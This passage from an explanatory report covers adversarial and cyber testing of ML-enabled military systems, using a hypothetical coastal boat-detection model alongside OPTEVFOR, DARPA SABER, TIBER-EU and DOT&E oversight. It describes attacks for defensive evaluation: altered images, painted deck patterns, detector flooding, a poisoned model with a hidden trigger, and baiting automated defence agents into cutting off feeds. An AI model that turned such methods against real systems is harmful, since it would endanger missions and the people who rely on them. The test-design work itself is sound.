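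The extra attempts do improve the estimates for the later steps. Sixteen attempts have now started from inside the network, and three of them have affected the mission. The testers can estimate the overall rate as

12/20 × 3/16 ≈ 11%.

This assumes that attackers who needed help getting in are as capable once inside as those who got in unaided. They may not be, so the report should also give the unassisted 10%.

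How serious a finding is depends partly on what the attack required. OPTEVFOR considers what testers granted by white card and any physical access, credentials, specialist knowledge and custom tools the attack needed. If two attacks do the same damage, one from the public internet using freely available code is more urgent than one that began with a white-carded administrator's password.

### Attack, ordinary error or drift

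The ship model and the analysts make mistakes even when nobody is attacking the model. Suppose they fail to report 5% of fast boats in time on nights without an attack. The chance of two or more failures among 20 boats on such nights would then be about 26%. The two failures in the example are therefore weak evidence that an attack had an effect until someone traces each one to an altered picture.

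Testers can use replay to check whether an intruder's alteration to a picture caused the model's error. They run the original and altered pictures through the same version of the model. If the model correctly labels the original as a fast boat but labels the altered one as a fishing vessel, the alteration caused the error. If the model gets both wrong, testers should not count the attempt as having changed the output, because the model was wrong even without the alteration.

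A painted boat has no unaltered original for comparison, so testers need control passes. They might fly over the painted boat 40 times and over the same boat with its deck plainly covered 40 times, alternating so that both get the same mix of light and weather. Suppose the model mislabels the painted boat 18 times and the covered one six times.

- Error rate with the paint: 18 ÷ 40 = 45%
- Error rate without it: 6 ÷ 40 = 15%
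- Difference due to the paint: 30 percentage points

If the passes are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 49 points. Reporting that the paint "worked 45% of the time" would attribute to it about six errors that the model would probably have made anyway.

Gradual drift in the inputs can make the results of a test lasting several weeks harder to interpret. For example, autumn fog can make the model worse at recognising every boat, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the attacks. To tell the causes apart, testers can run the same few hundred recorded pictures through the model every day and compare its performance on them with its performance on new pictures.

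| Replayed pictures | New pictures of ordinary boats | New pictures of attacked boats | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Same error rate | More errors | A more effective attack |
| Same answers | More errors | More errors, by a similar amount | Drift, or a dirty or faulty camera |
| Different answers | Any result | Any result | A change to the model, its settings or its software |

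A frozen model should give the same answers to the same pictures, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. If the answers change, an engineer may have installed an update without telling anyone, or an intruder may have replaced the model file. The file's hash shows whether it changed, and the access logs may show who changed it. An intruder who subtly degrades every picture could make the change look like drift, but the hashes recorded at the camera and the server would not match.

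### When the response does the harm

Defenders can damage the mission themselves. Suppose that in one of the four attempts that stalled inside the network, a defender sees strange traffic from the camera gateway and blocks it for 40 minutes. The intruder never touches a picture, but the ship model receives none from that camera during the block, so a fast boat passes unreported.

The outcome was a failure for the mission, even though an ordinary security report would record a success because the defender detected the intruder and contained the attack. Testers should score it as a mission effect caused by the response, which raises the total from two attempts in 20 to three, or 15%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 38%. They should also check whether an attacker could provoke the same block on purpose. If so, a smuggler needs only to generate some suspicious network traffic shortly before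 the boat arrives, which is much easier than fooling the model.

Blocking may still be the right decision. In the example, an intruder who entered the network hid a boat in two of 12 attempts, or one in six. If the analysts have no other source of information, a blocked feed hides every boat that passes. On those numbers, a 40-minute block is worthwhile only if it ends an intrusion that would otherwise have continued for more than four hours (6 × 40 minutes). With a second camera or a good radar, the analysts would miss fewer boats during a block. The calculation also ignores other harm, such as an intruder copying the model, which could justify a much longer block.

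If the analysts' screens show no fast boats and don't report the block, the analysts may assume that the sea is empty. A message that the camera is offline lets them turn to the radar or ask a patrol boat to look. Testers should record how long the analysts take to realise that the feed has stopped, and which machine the defenders reconnect first.

Automated defence will make such mistakes faster. Harper (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* that the US Army, through Project Griffin, wants AI agents to read data from its network sensors and take defensive action automatically. An Army official worried that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack. A test of such a system needs storyboards in which the attacker tries to make the agent disconnect something the mission depends on. Quiet nights also matter more, because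 an agent may act on a false alarm before a person has read it.

### Turning results into findings

After the event, OPTEVFOR convenes a scoring board. The board checks that the team collected all the required data and identifies any deviations from the plan and limits on the test. It does this within 30 days of the data upload for a single system, or 45 days for a whole ship or aircraft. For the coastal system, the board should notice if one camera's clock was wrong or the drones received a new model halfway through the test.

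OPTEVFOR defines a cyber deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of weaknesses, that would let an adversary affect the mission from a specific foothold. This definition suits ML-enabled systems well because minor weaknesses can combine into a serious one. An outdated web service, an unsigned picture and a detector threshold set slightly too high might each look minor in a separate report, but together they let an intruder on the gateway hide a boat. The coastal programme should record them as one finding with one owner. If they are recorded separately, the network team may wait a year to fix its part because a scanner rated it "medium".

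The handbook covers cyber tests in general and gives procedures but no results. OPTEVFOR prepares its post-test products on classified systems, so outsiders can see how it scores a test but seldom see its findings.

### SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to build the kind of attacking team that these tests need. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown, because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under conditions they controlled. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist".

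SABER's plan covers 24 months: four of preparation, nine testing a self-driving ground vehicle, nine testing drones and two to wrap up. Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments. The team sets a baseline in the first, using only existing tools. It then adds new tools, which may combine printed patterns, attacks on the model, network intrusion and electronic interference with sensors. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists DOT&E, US Cyber Command and the NSA among the partners.

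The rules on access are stricter than in most research. Under DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the attackers get no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model files in advance. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. Results from different levels should be kept separate, for the same reason as results from white-carded attempts.

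The FAQ also does not guarantee that the system's owners will retrain on data the attackers have poisoned, although the programme will test poisoned pipelines. If the owners do not retrain, testers should record a poisoning attempt as untested rather than failed.

Bastian's slides measure the damage as P = N ÷ B, where B is the system's performance without an attack and N its performance under attack. The red team's effectiveness is

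R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so P = 0.5. If T = 0.6 and C = 0.4, then R = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If the team later prepares the same attack in half the time, T falls to 0.3 and R rises to 2.5. That 25% improvement exceeds SABER's 20% target for the third experiment, yet the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. R is reasonable for judging a red team, but a programme assessing how well its vehicle copes should use P alone.

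The formula has two further problems as the slides present it. For drones, the slides use the mission failure rate as N and the success rate as B. A stronger attack then raises P and lowers R, the red team's score. Using the success rate under attack as N would fix this. The slides also call 1 ÷ R a proxy for security risk, but 1 ÷ R is small when attacks are quick, cheap and damaging, so it works better as a measure of how hard the system is to attack. DARPA may have corrected both points since March 2025.

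SABER's scope leaves gaps that a programme would have to fill. It excludes generative AI, so its methods would cover the coastal ship model but not the assistant. It counts only effects that come through the AI, so hacking a vehicle's steering directly is out of scope, even though it would harm the mission just as much. SABER also doesn't aim to improve the defences, though the attackers will share feedback with the system's owners.

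No results from either exercise appear to be public as of early December 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract of about $3.9 million that DARPA awarded to BAE Systems on 1 February. If the 24 months began around then, the ground-vehicle exercise would still be under way. Results may remain unpublished even after it ends, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

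In its annual report for 2025, DOT&E says that test facilities, policy and staff must keep pace with technologies that include autonomy and AI. That describes what testing needs, but doesn't show how well any particular system resists attack.

### Threat-led testing of European banks

Banks in the European Union undergo a civil version of these tests. The European Central Bank published a common framework for them, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminal or state groups are likely to attack the bank and what methods they use. A red team then uses those methods to attack the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks.

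Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. The defenders believe that any attack they find is real, so their detection times are more realistic than those from a military exercise that everyone has known about for months. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, which serves the same purpose as a white card. Attackers and defenders cooperate mainly at the end, when they replay the attack together and discuss what each side saw.

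The same approach could work for a bank's fraud-detection model. The attackers would try to get test payments past it, and the mission effect would be a payment that neither the model nor the staff stopped in time. But a bank cannot easily freeze a live fraud model for twelve weeks while real criminals change their methods. Testers would therefore have to record the model's version for every attempt and compare only attempts made against the same version.

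Keeping tests secret and running them on live systems also create risks that the coastal programme could accept only on some nights. A defender who believes an attack is real may call the police or shut down a service that customers need, so the control team has to be ready to step in. On the coast, a patrol boat might chase a hired smuggler through rough seas at night. The programme could keep the network attacks secret from its defenders while telling the patrol crews which boats are part of the test.

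Outsiders can copy the method, but banks report their findings to the authorities and do not normally publish them. So there is no public success rate for attacks on a bank's models to compare with the invented 10%.

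## Deciding whether to field the system, and when to test again

In the coastal test, two of 20 attempts to hide a boat succeeded, and a third boat slipped past while a defender was blocking a camera feed. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. An official now has to decide whether analysts may rely on the system, and that decision depends heavily on how the testers report their findings.

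### What a useful finding contains

The finding "camera gateway runs outdated software, severity medium" doesn't help the official decide whether to field the system, because it doesn't relate the outdated software to boats. A useful finding has five parts.

| Part | Coastal example |
|---|---|
| Path | Through an old web service on the shore-camera gateway to pictures that the ship model had not yet labelled |
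| Layers passed | Firewall, input detector (scores below its threshold of 0.80), analysts |
| Mission effect | Two of 20 fast boats not reported within ten minutes |
| Root cause | Shore cameras do not sign their pictures, so the server cannot detect an altered one |
| Confidence | High that the alteration changed the labels, because replays confirmed it; low on how often the attack would succeed |

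Testers can check a proposed root cause by asking whether the attack would still work from another starting point after the repair. Even with the web service patched, an intruder on a maintenance laptop could alter the same pictures, so the root cause is the missing signatures and the web service was only a way in.

Testers should state their confidence that the attack works separately from their confidence in its success rate. The official can then order a repair based on the replays alone, without waiting for enough trials to narrow the interval around that rate.

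### Fix, restrict, accept or refuse

*Fix and retest* makes sense if the repair will be ready before the system is badly needed. But repeating the same test gives only weak evidence that the repair worked. If the attack still succeeded 10% of the time, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 new attempts would all fail. Replaying the altered pictures is a better check, because once the cameras sign their pictures, the server should reject every altered one.

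*Restricting use* keeps the weak part of the system out of service. Analysts could look at shore-camera pictures themselves and use the model only on the drones' pictures, which already carry signatures. Software should enforce the restriction, because people tend to stop following a rule in a memo when the shift changes. Testers also need to check that analysts can still report a boat within ten minutes despite the extra work.

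*Accepting the risk* requires a comparison with whatever the new system replaces. Suppose the old system misses 20% of fast boats. The new one misses 5% of those whose crews do not attack it and, at the pessimistic end of the interval, 32% of those whose crews do. If *a* is the share of crews that attack, the two systems miss equally many boats when

0.05 × (1 − *a*) + 0.32 × *a* = 0.20, which gives *a* ≈ 56%.

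The flawed new system is the better one unless more than half of the smugglers learn the attack. The calculation leaves out attacks that nobody tried, and *a*, the share of smugglers who learn the attack, will grow if the method spreads. Whoever accepts the risk should therefore sign for it by name. The acceptance should have an expiry date and specify an event that would end it early, such as the first confirmed use of the attack.

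*Refusing to field* the system is right when the harm is grave, no restriction would contain it, and nobody would notice the attack in progress. A 10% attack success rate would be much more serious if the ship model's label alone could trigger a warning shot.

### When a fix opens another path

Lowering the detector's threshold would catch most of the altered pictures, but it would also make the detector easier to flood with false alarms. Planners can compare fixes by estimating the attacker's chance of success on each attack path.

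| Option | By altering pictures | By flooding the detector | Attacker's better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Lower the threshold | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Patch the web service | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Sign pictures at the camera | 1% | 5% | 5% |

With the lower threshold, an attacker who tries both paths will settle on flooding and succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, even though the average success rate over the two paths falls from 7.5% to 7%. Planners should therefore rank fixes by the last column and adjust for the effort each attack takes. Flooding may need only a stolen partner account, while altering pictures took a skilled team, so the lower threshold is probably even worse than these rates suggest.

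Signing comes out best, but it can fail without any attacker. If a camera's certificate expires, the server rejects all pictures from that camera and the analysts can no longer see that stretch of coast. The programme could patch the web service this week, then add signatures and test certificate renewal next month.

### Changes that void earlier results

The Department of Defense requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. Its manual on AI-enabled systems lists new sensors, new data, new data feeds, model updates and drift as reasons to measure performance again. It does not specify which tests each kind of change requires, so each programme has to work that out. The following would be a reasonable start for the coastal system.

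| Change | Layers affected | Smallest adequate retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained ship model | Robust training, input detector, analysts | Run the independent dataset and recorded attacks; build new adaptive attacks; fly if any class of vessel gets clearly worse |
| New camera | Model, detector, signatures, matching with radar | Collect real pictures from that camera; fly over painted and covered boats; run one live shift |
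| Model compression | Robust training, detector | Repeat the attacks on the drone's own computer and compare with the server version |
| Rotated keys | Encryption, mutual authentication, signatures, backups | Connect one device of each type; confirm that the server refuses the old keys; open an old backup |
| Changed firewall rule | Network separation, monitoring, input screens | Scan from both sides; send a test picture and a hostile text through the whole system at the busiest hour |
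| Patched library | Every program that uses it | Replay pictures on a copy and compare labels and scores; restart every machine from cold |
| New detector threshold | Detector, analysts' queue | Rescore logged pictures; attack the new threshold; run one busy shift |

A change invalidates only the test results that depended on the part that changed. Rotating keys doesn't change the ship model's accuracy figures, although a mistake could lock out every drone. A library patch can affect more than its description suggests. If the patched library decodes JPEGs slightly differently, the model receives different pixel values, and a detector that relies on fine detail may need a new threshold.

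Small changes also add up. Suppose a monthly release passes if its accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the previous month's. A model that loses 0.8 points a month would pass every time and be 9.6 points worse after a year. Testers should therefore compare each release with the last version that went through a full operational test.

People under pressure forget to report changes, so the release software should check for them. It can store hashes of the tested model, settings, firewall rules and libraries, and block any release that differs until somebody records the matching retest. A rented assistant needs a daily test with a set of known questions instead, since its provider may change the model without notice.

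Test results can expire even if the system doesn't change. The manual also lists the "rapidly changing threat environment" as a reason to re-evaluate. If a researcher publishes a better way to design deck patterns, last year's result that a team found none in three weeks is out of date.

### The November 2026 outages

Security work can itself stop a system. On 21 October 2026, the NSA (2026) recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. On 17 November, its classified internal network went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to the PHP patching, after which some systems did not "come back up" as expected.

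Matishak (2026) reports three days of disruption in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*. Matishak's earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026), explains that the NSA staggered staff arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network. A source quoted there said that classified national security work was not impeded.

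Several other large outages happened within the same week, but the evidence does not tie them to security patching. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft traced its failure partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer. Microsoft did not disclose the purpose of the fix. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan Chase a software bug, while a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights for more than four hours. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

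For the coastal programme, the NSA's trouble is a reason to restart patched machines from cold before relying on them, and to test what happens when every drone and analyst reconnects at once. Microsoft's defect went undetected for months, so two weeks without problems after a change is weak evidence that it is safe. The programme should be able to undo each change for much longer than two weeks.

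Delaying patches until a full retest is finished is also dangerous. Attackers were widely exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual servers, about five days after the patch came out, according to an August 2026 commentary from the training organisation SANS. Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules* reports that American civilian agencies now have as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. They can get more time by disconnecting the affected system.

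A programme that has three days to patch its servers needs a retest that takes only one day. It can prepare the replay pictures and a copy of the server in advance, patch the copy on the first day, and then patch one live server before the rest. If the patched copy fails the retest, disconnecting the vulnerable part gives the programme more time, provided the analysts have practised working without it.

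### Watching the system after fielding

The Department of Defense also requires testers to support monitoring of the fielded system, with timely detection of data drift, automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

A simple drift alarm counts labels. Suppose the ship model normally sees 400 vessels a day and labels 10% of them as fast boats. The expected count is 40, with a standard deviation of

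√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6.

An alarm set three standard deviations below the average goes off when the daily count falls below 22. If a poisoned model hides three fast boats a day, the average drops only from 40 to 37, and the alarm will hardly ever sound. Over 30 days, though, the shortfall is 90 boats. The standard deviation for that period is about 33, so the shortfall is 2.7 standard deviations, which would justify an investigation. Real traffic varies more than this because of storms and fishing seasons, so the programme should compare each month with the same month in earlier years.

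No such count will reveal a backdoor that hides one boat a month. To supplement the alarm, the programme can send its own fast boat past the cameras at unannounced times, which provides a few cases each month where the right answer is known. These tests will still miss a backdoor that responds only to an orange square on the deck, unless the test boat has one.

The drones reject models with old version numbers, so to return to an earlier model, the programme has to sign and issue it again under a new, higher number. Two people should have to approve that signature, since it deliberately bypasses a protection. The programme should also restore the detector threshold and libraries that testers used with the old model.

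The manual does not explain how to protect the earlier version. Like a backup of the training data, that version has to date from before any poisoning, so the programme should keep the recent models and at least the last model that passed a full operational test, however old it is.

The retraining account must not be able to write to the place where that model is stored. Copies should be kept on storage that permits no changes, under keys that the server's administrators do not hold, and the test organisation can keep its own record of the hashes. Before restoring the model, the programme also has to find out how the intruder got in. SANS points out that a patch closes a vulnerability but does not show whether someone has already exploited it. An intruder who still has access could poison the restored system again.

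Twice a year, the team should rehearse going back to the old model on a few drones and time it. If reloading it takes two days, the analysts need a safer way to work in the meantime, such as looking at the pictures without labels.

### Whether continuous monitoring can replace a test

On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced the five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It replaces the Risk Management Framework, the procedure behind the authorisation to operate. The department criticised the Framework for its static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments.

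1. *Design:* engineers build security into the architecture.
2. *Build:* they implement the design as the system reaches initial operating capability, the point at which the first users can work with it.
3. *Test:* testers validate and stress the system before full operating capability.
4. *Onboard:* automatic monitoring starts when the system is deployed.
5. *Operations:* dashboards and alerts let defenders respond to threats immediately.

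Its ten principles include automation, reuse of assessments across systems, and monitoring that keeps the authorisation up to date. For a system that changes every month, such monitoring is an improvement on a certificate that may be years old. The monitors can report an unpatched server or a changed firewall rule on the day it appears.

Monitoring cannot show how the system would cope with an attack that nobody has made, and a lack of alerts does not prove that nobody has attacked. If monitoring detects 20% of attacks and there have been five, the chance that it caught none is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. A network monitor would detect none of the attacks that use painted decks.

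Evidence from continuous monitoring therefore cannot replace a dedicated test, and the department does not treat it as a replacement. The Construct keeps a separate test phase, and one of its principles is to use threat-informed testing to validate security. Monitoring can make tests smaller and better targeted by showing which parts have changed and providing false-alarm rates from months of ordinary operation. The announced order of the phases is less reassuring, because full testing comes after initial operating capability. The first users could be depending on a system before an adversarial team has attacked it.

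In Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies calls the Construct "a rearranging of current processes under a new name". Shea wants penetration testing during design and measurable survivability figures in the build phase, and warns that defenders who can disconnect systems in real time could remove a capability at a critical moment, much as the blocked camera did in the coastal test.

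### Who checks the testers

A programme manager whose career depends on delivering the system has reasons to set lenient alarm thresholds and to call a retest unnecessary. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to report on test results independently of the weapons' developers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. According to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, Hegseth wrote in his memo that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid fielding. He projected in the memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In November 2025, Military Times reports, Hegseth described the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

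That position is coherent, and the comparison of the old and new coastal systems shows how it can be right. But the calculation relied on an estimate of how often attacks succeed, which only testing can provide.

GAO's audit of 30 June 2026 found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. GAO relied heavily on accounts from staff, who were not neutral because their office had just lost most of its posts. The number of posts lost and the disruption to data access are firmer evidence.

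The cuts were deeper in land warfare than in cyber assessment. In GAO's table of civilian positions, the cyber assessment programme fell from 10 to 5 and was back to 9 by January 2026, while the land warfare area fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The table covers only 89 of the 126 positions that existed before the cuts, so it probably understates the loss.

Faster routes to fielding receive the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a streamlined way of buying weapons. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. If the coastal system took this route, a test force such as OPTEVFOR might still attack it, but DOT&E would probably not review the test plan.

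Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts in a letter of 12 August, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They wrote that by May 2026 the department had still not justified the reorganisation or given Congress the analysis it had required. They noted that the department had addressed none of GAO's 13 earlier recommendations on test policy. GAO records that the department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

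By then the public had also lost easy access to the results. On 30 July 2026, according to the watchdog group POGO, DOT&E removed links to 25 years of annual reports. It had sent the latest report to Congress only in March. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The department called the removal of the reports "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. An official said more specifically that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. Critics reply that the law requires an unclassified annual report that needs no special handling, and that another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate both laws. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers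 for Common Sense called it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in spending.

Removing the reports does little to address the worry about AI, though the worry is reasonable, since language models are good at combining scattered facts from thousands of pages. The reports were already unclassified, anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open many of them on 17 August, and POGO has published links to copies. A foreign intelligence service will have had its own copies for years. The removal most affects those who would not have thought to save the reports, including people in civil programmes looking for examples of how complete systems fail under attack.
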